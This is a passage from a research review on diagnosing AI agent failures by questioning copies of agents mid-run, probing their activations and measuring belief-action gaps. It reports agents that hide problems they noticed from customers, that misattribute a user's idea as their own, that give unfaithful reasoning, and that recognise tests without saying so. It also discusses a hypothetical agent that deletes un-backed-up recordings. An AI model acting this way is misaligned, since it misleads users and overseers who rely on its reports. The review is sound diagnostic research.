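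Agents that operate a computer through its screen face more ordinary disruptions. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added nine such disruptions to an existing set of desktop tasks, producing 3,321 tasks. The disruptions include pop-ups, changes of screen resolution, overlapping windows, accidental clicks and a lost network connection. Even minor ones could make agents perform substantially worse.

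A pop-up that covers nothing important doesn't misstate anything, so many of these disruptions are distractions and not false cues in the strict sense. The case studies are more useful for diagnosis than the overall drop. They follow UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model specialised in operating screens:

- It clicked on pop-ups unnecessarily, even when the button it needed was in full view.
- When an outside event closed a window, it took this for the result of its own previous action. The screen was accurate, and the model misunderstood how it had come about, which is a Level 2 error.
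- With no network connection, it kept trying to carry out the task, apparently assuming that the computer had started in working order.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of an agent assuming that things have gone as intended. The agent has to send new passwords to two colleagues. It messages the first, then tries to open a chat with the second. The attempt fails and the screen still shows the first chat, but the agent proceeds as if it had worked and sends the second person's password to the first.

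The moments when an agent is likely to act on a false cue are hard to reproduce, because the agent may take a different route each time. MIRAGE-Bench therefore saves everything the agent has seen up to the step before the likely mistake and asks various models for the next action. This resembles a SAGAT freeze, except that the experimenter asks what the agent will do, not what it thinks is on the screen. A language model acting as judge then has to infer from the action whether the agent misread the situation.

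### Bad advice from the user

Misleading information can also come from the person who sets the task. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added plausible but wrong suggestions to tasks from six benchmarks and compared agents' results with and without them. The suggestions usually began with "I think", and one might name the wrong file as the source of a bug. The task and its correct solution stayed the same, so an agent could ignore the advice and still succeed.

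All five models did worse on most of the benchmarks when given the advice. The largest relative drop was 46.7%, when Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on command-line tasks fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 generally had the smallest drops, between 6% and 16%. The one exception among the 30 comparisons was a case where Gemini 3.7 Flash scored slightly higher with the advice.

Agents are supposed to do what users want, so following a user's advice differs from believing a false display. In an average of 92.1% of runs on simulated customer-service tasks, the models recognised in their private reasoning that there was a problem with the request. But Gemini models never told the customer in 23% to 34% of the runs where they had recognised the problem. Someone who saw only the conversation in those runs would conclude that the model had been fooled.

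Wu and colleagues also tried telling the agent exactly which suggestion was wrong and instructing it not to follow it. This cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 46.7% to 3.3%, which is good evidence that the wrong suggestions had caused the failures. But for Gemini 3.7 Flash on a set of real software bugs, the drop shrank only from 10.5% to 7.9%. Because the agent had been told the truth, a false belief is a poor explanation for the remaining drop.

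Agents can also misreport where an idea came from, which matters when diagnosing failures from transcripts. Two models more than doubled their rate of presenting the suggested idea as their own when they worked on the software bugs with misleading advice. In one run, the user suggested changing how a login form cleaned its input. The agent later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem", as though it had come up with the idea itself.

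Wu and colleagues used a language model to find these statements in runs with and without the advice, since an agent might reach the same wrong idea on its own. This comparison makes the increase more convincing, although it was measured in only two models and depends on how the language model classified the statements. An investigator who took such a statement at face value would record a mistake in the agent's reasoning and miss the false information that prompted it.

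### True information that agents ignore

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents use true information that they come across, as they would if they were simply credulous. The experiments left complete solutions where agents would find them. On two benchmarks, the solution was a file in the working folder, with a name such as "solution.sh". On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, it was a command whose documentation said that it returned the complete solution.

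| Benchmark | Runs in which the solution came up | Runs in which the agent used or opened it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

The ranges cover three models. On Terminal-Bench, the gap is smaller than it may look, because an agent can't use a file it hasn't come across. In runs where the agent came across the file, the models used it about 46% to 63% of the time. The gap on the other two benchmarks is very large however it is calculated.

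Suspicion of a trap does not seem to explain why the agents left the solution unused. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning of two models over the three steps after each sighting, and it found no run in which the agent avoided the solution out of suspicion. On the software bugs, more than 96% of the runs that left the solution unused never mentioned it. One model also used the solution more often when it reasoned more, in 11% of Terminal-Bench runs at the lowest reasoning setting and 37% at the highest, which would be odd if careful thought led it to reject the file.

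This evidence is persuasive but not conclusive, because developers train models not to cheat, and a model could avoid an obvious answer file without writing down why. But prompting the model to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant raised use of the file from 37% to 53%, so at least some of the neglect was a failure to connect the file with the task.

Agents therefore accept false search results and overlook true solutions, probably because they asked for the search results and not for the solutions. Engländer and colleagues conclude that current agents use the environment to fetch information they expect and seldom change their plans in response to what they find. The backup agent fits this description, since it opened the status page to learn whether the backup was complete but opened the log only to find out where the copies went.

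### Why a followed cue is hard to interpret

An adoption rate counts every followed cue the same way, whether the agent missed the contrary evidence, misjudged it, or doubted the cue but followed it anyway.

The reasoning text shows such differences. Yang and colleagues found that when two Qwen models passed on a wrong number from the code executor, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, respectively, and had included the correct number in 73% and 64%. Clearer evidence would do little for an agent that has already written down the right answer. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 4.1% for mentioning a conflict and 0.8% for including the correct number, but OpenAI releases only a summary of that model's reasoning, so it may have noticed more than the summary shows. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content included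 a warning to the user.

Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three open models just after the code executor's first result. The classifier could distinguish corrupted results from correct ones almost perfectly. But a classifier can detect information that the model never uses. Half of the corrupted numbers also had the wrong sign, which may have made them easy to spot.

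The override rate also does not establish what an agent believed. It relies on separate runs without the tool, which show that the model can produce the right answer, but not that it had that answer in mind when the false result arrived. To find that out, the experimenter would have to question the agent after it receives the false result and before it acts, asking both what the tool reported and what is true.

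## Questioning agents in the middle of a run

Researchers put SAGAT questions to a computer program years before language models could use tools. Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a simulated army commander in ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and reasoning. *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams* (Gonzalez, Saner et al., 2010) reports that they chose SAGAT to evaluate the commander's SA because other researchers had already validated the method with people in several fields.

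*Situation Awareness of Commanders*, by Juarez-Espinosa and Gonzalez, describes a test in which a simulated commander learned about the enemy from three software scouts. The researchers could make the scouts' reports less complete and less accurate. A separate program stopped the simulation and asked the commander eight questions, such as where the enemy forces were and which standard formation they were using. The questions covered only Levels 1 and 2.

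The commander scored 7 out of 8 when each scout had a 35% chance of leaving something out of a report, and 5.8 when the chance was 80%. The score fell as expected, but the researchers also made the reports less accurate and moved the scouts, so it's unclear which change caused the drop. The commander may have scored as high as 5.8 partly because it used the enemy's standard formations to guess where unreported units were. As with people, a correct SAGAT answer doesn't show whether the program had the information or assumed it.

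Gonzalez and colleagues call this use of SAGAT successful, but say they still needed to compare the program's answers with those of human commanders. That comparison matters if the program is meant to imitate a person. An investigator who wants to know why an AI agent deleted some files doesn't need the agent to think like a person, and can compare its answers with ground truth instead.

ACT-R also stores knowledge as separate, labelled records, so the researchers could have looked up the commander's understanding of the battlefield without asking questions. A language model has no such records, so questioning it is more useful.

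*Towards Benchmarking Situational Awareness of Large Language Models* (Tang, Chu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SA-Bench, a set of 1,966 questions that test language models on Endsley's three levels. About half cover Levels 1 and 2 and ask what ships can do, given their technical data. The rest cover Level 3 and ask the model to predict events from news articles, such as where an attack will take place. GPT-4o did best overall but trailed people by as much as 18.1%, though today's models are much stronger.

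SA-Bench gives the model the relevant documents, and the model's only task is to answer questions about them. A high score shows that the model can understand a situation when asked to, but not that it will notice a line in a log while freeing disk space.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*, list SA-Bench among tests of the other "situational awareness", a model's knowledge of itself.

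### Asking a copy of the agent

To learn what an agent believes during a task, an investigator can question a copy of it:

1. Save the prompt exactly as the model received it at step t, including the instructions, the list of tools and the history.
2. Make a copy and add one question to the end.
3. Record the copy's answer, or the probability it gives to each possible answer.
4. Discard the copy.
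5. Let the original run continue from the saved prompt, which doesn't contain the question.

The copy should have no working tools, because it might otherwise look for the answer by running a command on the real server. If the harness has shortened the history to save space, the investigator should copy the shortened version, since that is all the model had.

In the backup case, the investigator could ask the agent whether last night's backup finished, once after it reads the log at step 3 and again after it reads the status page at step 9. The correct answer is "no" both times. Comparing the two answers helps locate the failure.

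| Answer after the log | Answer after the status page | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, or don't know | Yes | The agent never took in the log line (Level 1) |
| No | Yes | The agent took in the log line, but the page changed its mind (Level 2) |
| No | No | The agent knew about the failure and deleted the recordings anyway, or thought an older copy survived |

A second question, whether any complete backup exists, would distinguish between the two possibilities in the last row. It should go to a fresh copy so that the first question can't influence the answer.

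*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) used this procedure with agents that search for information. At every decision point, the researchers asked one copy of the agent how useful the latest result had been, and another how likely the agent was to succeed if it continued and if it answered immediately. They recorded unreadable replies as missing rather than guessing their meaning. The agents rarely stopped searching when they judged the results useless.

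The researchers also used copies to find out whether the agent would have answered correctly if it had stopped. They replayed the same history with an instruction to finish, which the agents obeyed at 89% to 98% of decision points, and checked the answer. This gave them a ground truth for the question about stopping, which they could not get from the original run.

An investigator can also go back to a moment in a run long after the run has ended and ask the agent new questions as it was then, which isn't possible with a pilot after an accident. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), researchers privately questioned models during group discussions and kept the answers out of the chat, so they could later rebuild the input for each question from the saved logs. The rebuilt input matched the original for all 8,840 questions they checked. They then asked the same questions with different instructions,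 such as to give the model's own answer or the group's conclusion, without rerunning any discussion.

Discarding the copy matters because a question can change what the model does next. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) used this effect deliberately, inserting questions into a model's reasoning to steer it towards the right answer. The researchers could partly predict whether a question would help from how it changed the model's internal state. An agent's original run continues unaffected by questions put to the copy, whereas a SAGAT researcher has to assume that the questions don't change how a pilot flies afterwards.

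Copying an agent also makes large samples easier to collect. Endsley wanted 30 to 60 answers to each question, which takes many pilots and flights. An investigator can question 50 copies of one agent at the same point in its run. Their answers would show how consistently the model answers from that history, but not how other runs of the task would go.

The procedure stops the task, as in SAGAT, but lets the copy consult the whole history, as a controller in SPAM can consult the radar. Gonzalez and colleagues describe an experiment in which this choice mattered for people. Participants played a simulation over several days and answered questions with the display either covered or visible. Working memory predicted their scores only when the display was covered. Covering an agent's display would mean deleting text from its prompt. Because the model works from that text at every step, the questions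 would then go to a different agent from the one that took the action.

### Agents that overlook what they have just seen

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) used questions to study why agents ignore new information. Their agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text. In one example, an agent looking for a knife arrives at a table, and the simulator reports that a knife is on it. The agent then thinks that it still needs to find a knife and looks elsewhere. This resembles the part of the backup case in which the agent has evidence of the failure and does not use it. It is the opposite of trusting the false status page, because here the agent ignores a true cue.

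The researchers asked yes-or-no questions about the relevant fact, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and measured the difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no". A logit is the score a language model gives each candidate word before producing one, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The difference shows which answer is more likely and by how much. A difference of 2, for example, makes "yes" about seven times as likely as "no".

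A model may lean towards "yes" because of how a question is worded, whatever has happened in the task. To remove this bias, Wang and colleagues asked the same question with no history and subtracted the result:

raw belief = logit("yes") − logit("no"), with the history

question bias = logit("yes") − logit("no"), without the history

corrected belief = raw belief − question bias

They then multiplied the corrected belief by +1 if the true answer was "yes" and by −1 if it was "no". They call the result the True Belief Value. A positive value means that the agent leans towards the truth.

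Suppose we ask the agent whether there is a knife on the table, and there is one. With the history, "no" is ahead by 1, so the raw belief is −1. Without the history, "yes" is ahead by 0.5. Subtracting this from the raw belief gives a corrected belief of −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. Since the true answer is "yes", the True Belief Value is also −1.5, and the agent counts as having a false belief.

The subtraction is useful, but it may remove too much. A model with no history may lean towards "yes" because of the wording, or because it reasonably expects to find knives on tables. Subtracting this lean leaves the effect of the history on the model's answer, which isn't quite what the model believes. If the raw belief in this example had been +0.3, the model would have correctly answered "yes", but its True Belief Value would have been −0.2. An investigator should therefore report the raw answer too.

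#### Three questions around one action

Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning neglected what it had just observed. In each case, they measured the belief at three moments:

- **Before the previous action.** The True Belief Value was close to zero, so the agent had no strong view.
- **After the action but before its result.** The agent had formed a strong and wrong belief.
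- **After the result.** The belief moved slightly towards the truth but was still wrong.

The researchers call this "belief inertia". In their account, the agent forms an expectation about what its action will do and keeps it despite evidence against it. This resembles the representational errors in Jones's experiment with controllers.

The measurement at the third moment is less informative than it looks. The researchers chose cases where the agent's next thought ignored the observation, so a question asked just before that thought would probably also get a wrong answer. The second moment is more interesting, because the cases weren't chosen for whether the agent had a strong wrong expectation before it saw the result. To show that this expectation causes the agent to ignore the observation, the researchers would also need to measure it in cases where the agent noticed the observation. If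 agents form equally strong wrong expectations in those cases and then drop them, the expectation alone can't explain why agents ignore some observations.

Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's answer to the question with its next written thought in 100 sampled cases. The answer matched 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes". This is good evidence that the questions measure the view expressed in the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't establish that this view determines the action.

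The length of the history was not the main reason the agents ignored the observation. When the researchers cut the history to the last two turns, which still included the observation, the agents ignored it in 95% of cases. A long history could still cause an agent to miss a log line that it read six steps earlier among two hundred others.

Wang and colleagues trained the agents in these tests from two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, which have about three billion and 1.7 billion parameters. They trained some agents to imitate expert runs and others by trial and error with rewards. Both kinds showed belief inertia, but we can't infer from these figures how often a leading model in late 2026 would overlook a knife.

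### Correcting the belief

A wrong answer shows that the agent had a false belief, but the agent might have acted the same way without it. To find out, Wang and colleagues effectively ran a belief correction test. They returned to the same neglected observations, added a description of the true state of the environment to the history, and let the agent continue. The True Belief Value became positive for both kinds of agent, and their success rates rose markedly. The researchers concluded that the agents could reason well enough to succeed once they had the right belief.

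This is better evidence about cause than a correlation between SA and performance, because the researchers changed what the agent believed and watched the outcome. But the added description covered the state of the environment, so it may have included useful facts besides the one the agent had neglected. It also put the important information at the end of the prompt, which could have helped by drawing attention to it. A stricter test would add only the neglected fact and compare the result with runs that added an irrelevant true statement instead.

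In the backup case, the investigator would return to the saved prompt from just before step 10 and add, "No complete backup of the recordings exists." She would rerun the agent many times in each of three conditions, with this sentence, without it, and with a neutral sentence instead, such as one giving the date the server was installed. The following figures are invented.

| Deletions in 100 reruns with no addition | With a neutral sentence | With the correction | What it suggests |
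|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 88 | 5 | The false belief about the backup led to the deletion |
| 90 | 88 | 84 | The agent would usually delete the recordings whatever it believed about the backup |
| 90 | 30 | 5 | Almost any interruption makes the agent reconsider |

The correction should state the fact but not the right action. If the investigator adds "Do not delete the folder", the agent may obey without changing its mind about the backup. Wu and colleagues' correction of the users' bad advice had this ambiguity because it included both a fact and an instruction.

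The test also doesn't show where the false belief about the backup came from, because the agent might have held it before opening the status page. To attribute the belief to the page, the investigator would need answers from before and after step 9, or a matched run with an accurate page.

Wang and colleagues designed a remedy based on their diagnosis. Before choosing an action, the agent has to write down what it expected to see, compare that with what it saw, and update a short description of the situation. Forcing this comparison should help if agents fail because they keep their expectations despite contrary evidence. The remedy improved success rates on all three sets of tasks they tried, by an average of about 10 percentage points for the small trained models and about 3 points for DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that they prompted but did not train.

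Asking for more thought did not work as well as the comparison. On household tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded 49.8% of the time with the comparison and 46.3% when the researchers told it to reflect several times, even though repeated reflection used more text. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that an agent needs to notice a specific conflict, not just think for longer.

### Reading activations instead of asking

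Researchers can also look for an agent's beliefs inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Researchers can collect activations from many situations in which they know, for example, whether a door is open, and train a small classifier to predict that fact from the activations. AI researchers call this classifier a probe, but this section uses "activation probe" to avoid confusion with a question put to the agent.

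An activation probe reads the numbers that the model computed while choosing its action. Unlike a question, it doesn't make the model compute anything new and can't give the agent a hint. But a probe requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give outsiders for their leading models. It also needs labelled examples for each fact, while anyone who can send text to a model can ask it a new question immediately.

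An intermediate method is to ask a question but read the probabilities of the possible answers. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) did this with models that had to pick a secret target and stick to it during a conversation. The researchers numbered the candidates from 0 to 9, asked a separate copy after each turn which number it had selected, and recorded the probability of every digit. This shows when a model gives two candidates similar probabilities, which a single answer would hide. Wang and colleagues use logits in the same way. Both methods still depend on a question, unlike reading activations in the original run.

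Like Yang and colleagues' classifier, an activation probe can find information that the model doesn't use. It may also learn to predict failures without showing what the agent got wrong.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) ran into these limits with a small web agent, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* The agent visited live websites and had to choose each action from a list of those available on the page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist.

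The researchers trained an activation probe to detect these invented actions before the agent had written anything. Given one invented action and one valid action, the probe ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. When the researchers altered the activations along the direction the probe had identified, they corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones, so the direction did influence what the agent did.

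But the alteration lost much of its effect after a small change to how the prompt listed the actions, apparently because the probe had learned something tied to one format. The probe also didn't explain why the agent invented a search box. The agent might have believed that the page had one, or it might have decided to search without considering the page. Aghzal and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, because the invented actions usually reflected a plan that didn't fit the website. Asking the agent "Does this page have a search box?" could help test that explanation.

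### When the action doesn't follow from the belief

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to study agents that may know the facts and still act badly. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has made public. It had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. At every step, it saw the whole grid and whether it had the key. There were no false cues and nothing to remember, so a bad move had to come from misreading the grid or from choosing badly. The study covers 200 trajectories with 3,194 decisions.

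At each decision, the researchers recorded the agent's move and used activation probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, the key and the door. They used a second model to estimate how much the agent valued each possible situation. This relied on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would explain an agent's choices.

#### Splitting the loss in two

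Okcu and colleagues call the value an agent loses by not taking the best action its regret. They split the expected regret into two parts:

expected regret = belief-action gap + value of information

The belief-action gap is the difference between the best action available to the agent given its beliefs and the action it chose. The value of information is what the agent would gain, on average, by learning the true state before choosing.

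Suppose the agent in the backup case thinks there is an 80% chance that a complete backup exists, and values the outcomes as follows.

| Action | If a backup exists (80%) | If no backup exists (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 10 | −100 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 |
| Keep the folder | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given these beliefs, the agent should keep the folder. If it deletes the folder, the belief-action gap is 0 − (−12) = 12. If it could first learn whether a backup existed, it would delete the folder only when one did, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The value of information is therefore 8 − 0 = 8, and the expected regret is 12 + 8 = 20.

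If the agent keeps the folder instead, the gap is zero and the only loss is the 8 from not knowing. The first agent needs to act on its doubts, and the second would benefit from checking the backup.

Now suppose a false status page makes the agent 99% sure the backup exists. Deleting the folder has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so it is the best action given the agent's belief. The belief-action gap is zero, although the recordings are lost. The gap only measures whether the action fits the belief, so an investigator also has to compare the belief with ground truth to find out whether the agent understood the situation.

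#### What reasoning changed

Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made after reasoning with those it made when they forced it to choose immediately. The averages over all 3,194 decisions follow, in the value model's units, which have no meaning outside the study.

| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
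| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning reduced the belief-action gap by more than 40%, but total regret fell much less because the value of information rose. The activation probes became less accurate at decoding the state of the grid after reasoning. On states outside their training data, they placed the agent within one square of its true position 60.8% of the time, down from 95.5% before reasoning. This suggests that reasoning helped the model act on the information it already had but did not improve its representation of the grid.

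That reading is plausible, but the estimates behind it are rough.

The value model predicted only 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. If the estimated preferences are wrong, a sensible move can look inconsistent with them. The estimates fitted better after reasoning, which could partly explain why the gap shrank. The probes used activations from the last few words before the move. Those activations may mainly reflect the chosen direction, so a less accurate probe reading of the position doesn't necessarily mean that the agent no longer represented it.

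#### Asking about the grid

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model 38 direct questions, such as whether the square to the left was a wall and where the agent would be after moving up. They asked these separately and left the answers out when calculating the gap.

On 33 states from decisions that had gone wrong, the model correctly answered 93.9% of the questions about walls but 67.4% of those about whether the key was in a neighbouring square. When the researchers took the most common of ten answers, the second figure rose to 97%. A single wrong answer can therefore be a slip, which is a good reason to question several copies before concluding that an agent has a false belief.

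The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, asked it six questions about the grid, and made it name a move. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of its six answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. Most changes in the preferred move evidently did not come from a change in the facts the model reported.

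The model typically settled on its final move about halfway through its reasoning, and nearly always before it wrote that it had decided. So a question asked at the end of the reasoning may come well after the choice. In the backup case, the investigator should question a copy of the agent as soon as the status page arrives, before the model starts to reason about the deletion.

In another of the study's experiments, researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move when its confidence in its eventual choice had been below 70%, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when its confidence had been at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. Models can evidently follow a confident sentence whether or not it is true, so a correction used in the belief correction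 test should state a fact about the environment and leave the choice of action to the agent.

In three decisions, the model walked into a wall. When the researchers asked about the direction it had chosen, it correctly answered each time that the way was blocked. These look like pure decision failures, but there are only three, and Okcu and colleagues do not claim that their measurements identify the cause of each failure. The model may have detected the wall and disregarded it, or it may have detected the wall only because the researchers asked.

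## Which validity critiques carry over to agents

Critics of situation awareness probes say that the questions disturb the task, that a freeze tests memory, that the result depends on which questions the researcher picks, and that scores predict performance only modestly. Questioning a copy of an agent and then discarding it leaves the task undisturbed and mostly avoids the memory problem. But it also removes a safeguard of the SAGAT freeze, in which blank displays stop a pilot from looking up the answer. The copy keeps the agent's whole history, so it may work out the answer only because somebody asked.

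| Critique | With people | With a copied agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | A question can disturb the task or hint at something the person missed | The original run continues as before, but the hint can change the copy's answer |
| Memory | A freeze penalises people for not memorising what they can look up | Matters little until the harness shortens the history |
| Choice of questions | The score depends on what the researcher asks | Persists |
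| Weak link to performance | Modest correlations on average | Persists, with very little evidence so far |
| Answers worked out on the spot | Blank displays limit this in SAGAT | Becomes the main difficulty |

### Intrusion and memory

Questioning a copy of the agent can't disturb the original run, but the copy has to be exact. Codex's readable logs hold only a summary of the model's reasoning, so an investigator who rebuilds a prompt from them may question an agent that lacks some of the original's reasoning.

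The memory objection is much weaker while the log is still in the prompt, because the copy can consult it. The objection applies again once the harness has shortened the history. If the shorter version omits the line about the failed backup, the copy may answer wrongly even though the agent read the log carefully. An investigator who has kept both versions can give each to a separate copy and ask both copies the same question. If only the copy with the full history answers correctly, shortening the history probably removed the fact.

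Shortening an agent's history doesn't always hurt its performance. Wang and colleagues' remedy for belief inertia also replaced the growing history with a short description of the situation. Agents using it succeeded on about 71% of simulated science tasks, whether or not they had trained on similar ones. With a method that only compressed the history, agents succeeded on 67% of familiar tasks and 65% of unfamiliar ones. Since both methods shorten the history, the content of what the agent writes down seems to matter more than the length.

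### Choosing and wording the questions

Copies of an agent are easy to make, so an investigator can put each question on her list to a fresh copy and doesn't need SAGAT's random selection. But she still has to write the list, and hindsight can influence which questions she includes.

Small changes in wording can also change the answer. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language models play medical specialists examining a child with sudden psychiatric symptoms. Between consultations, they asked the agents, outside the conversation, whether an infection had triggered the illness. At the fifteenth consultation, the agent playing the paediatrician chose "neutral" when it only had to pick from "skeptical", "neutral" and "believes", but chose "believes" when it first had to name its top diagnosis. Real doctors disagree about the cause of this illness, which left more room for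 the wording to matter than there would be in a question about whether a backup exists.

A model may also interpret seemingly interchangeable questions differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models whether records of conversations and agent runs came from tests or from real use. GPT-5.4 almost never identified records from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but it identified more than 89% of the same records as tests when asked about the interaction's origin. Both answers may be reasonable, because a benchmark can consist of useful work.

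Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for one model could perform near chance on another, so they selected the best set for each model. That makes sense for learning what a model can recognise. But it could mislead a diagnosis, because the questions that best draw out a fact are also the most likely to produce it in a copy of the agent when the original never considered it.

### Answers worked out on the spot

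Suppose two agents delete the recordings in the backup case. The first noticed the failed backup in the log but later believed the status page instead. The second overlooked the log line. An investigator restores a copy of each agent from just after step 3 and asks whether last night's backup finished. Both copies find the line in the history and answer "no". She diagnoses a Level 2 failure in both cases, but the second agent's failure was at Level 1.

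Okcu and colleagues left their direct questions out of the belief-action gap because the model answers them in a separate pass, which may bring up information that did not affect the decision.

Correct answers usually tend to overstate what the original was using, because a question can lead a copy to a fact that the original neglected. A wrong answer is better evidence, at least if several copies give it, because the model missed the fact even when asked about it. Li and colleagues similarly reason that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. But GPT-5.4's answers about motivation show that a wrong answer can also come from a poorly chosen question.

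Prompted and unprompted evidence can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which the models mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. These figures can't show whether the newer model recognised more tests without mentioning them or was better at working out the answer once asked.

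An investigator can make the copy answer immediately, as Wang and colleagues did by reading the logits for "yes" and "no", so that it has less opportunity to work out the answer. If copies answer correctly only after several sentences of reasoning, they probably derived the answer during that reasoning. SPAM uses response times in a similar way. But an immediate correct answer doesn't prove that the original was using the fact, because the model can still pick out the log line while processing the question.

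### How well self-reports match behaviour

The agent has to examine itself to answer "Why did you delete the folder?", and the investigator usually has nothing to check its answer against. It can answer "Does a complete backup exist?" without examining itself, and she can check that answer against ground truth. But she still has to assume that the copy's answer reflects what guided the original, and research on self-reports is relevant to that assumption.

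Much of it tests whether a model's reasoning text mentions the things that influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on two models that are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

A newer experiment is closer to the false-cue problem because it varies whether the influence arrives through a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models for opinions on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees. They planted an identically worded cue about the user's views in either the user's message or a tool's output. Among the answers that followed the cue, they measured how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

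All 15 models stated this less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material such as emails. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user and tool by at most seven points. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models, sometimes only because they became less open about cues from the user.

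A false status page also reaches the agent through a tool, so the reasoning text may be least complete where the investigator needs it most. The parallel is imperfect because developers may train models to avoid admitting that they flatter users, whereas an agent has no obvious reason to hide that it relied on a status page.

#### Evidence that reports can be accurate

A model's reasoning text can be incomplete and still influence what the model does. Okcu and colleagues paired the description of one grid position with part of the reasoning from another, where the model had chosen a different move. The model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the move it had originally made. At least in that setting, the reasoning text affected the model's choice rather than only explaining it afterwards.

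Models can also learn to describe themselves accurately without training in self-description. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for fictional characters, each with hidden preferences. One character might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The researchers then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how much weight it gave each feature.

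Early in training, the model's choices already followed the hidden preferences well, but its reported weights correlated at only 0.25 with the weights implied by its choices. Later the correlation reached 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. In related work, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model trained to explain itself described its own behaviour better than the explanations used to train it did.

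Atkinson and colleagues point out that a report can be accurate without being grounded, meaning that it comes from the process it describes. To test for grounding, they measured which parts of the added training mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in 32 accurate reporters and 0.08 in 32 inaccurate ones. This suggests that the accurate models used some of the same mechanisms for both tasks.

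These results make it hard to dismiss self-reports altogether. But reporting a preference learned over thousands of examples is very different from reporting one log line read six steps ago. The ability was uneven even for preferences, and models with four and eight billion parameters ended up with reports that correlated negatively with their choices. It is therefore sensible to treat an agent's answers as evidence that needs checking for each model and task.

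### Suspicion of a test

An unexpected question mid-task might make a model suspect a test. That suspicion can change the copy's answer, though it can't affect the original run. A copy that decides the server is a mock-up might say that no real backup exists, which would be the right answer for the wrong reason. A question about last night's backup may also suggest that something went wrong with it and push every copy towards "no".

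Li and colleagues face this problem because their questions mention evaluation. Their main score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. If asking raises suspicion equally for both, the ranking stays the same and so does the score. Discrimination in QASA likewise separates knowledge from a general tendency to say "yes" or "no". But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their score gives only partial protection, because a question may raise suspicion more in ambiguous cases than in clear ones. They also assume, without testing it, that the models answer honestly.

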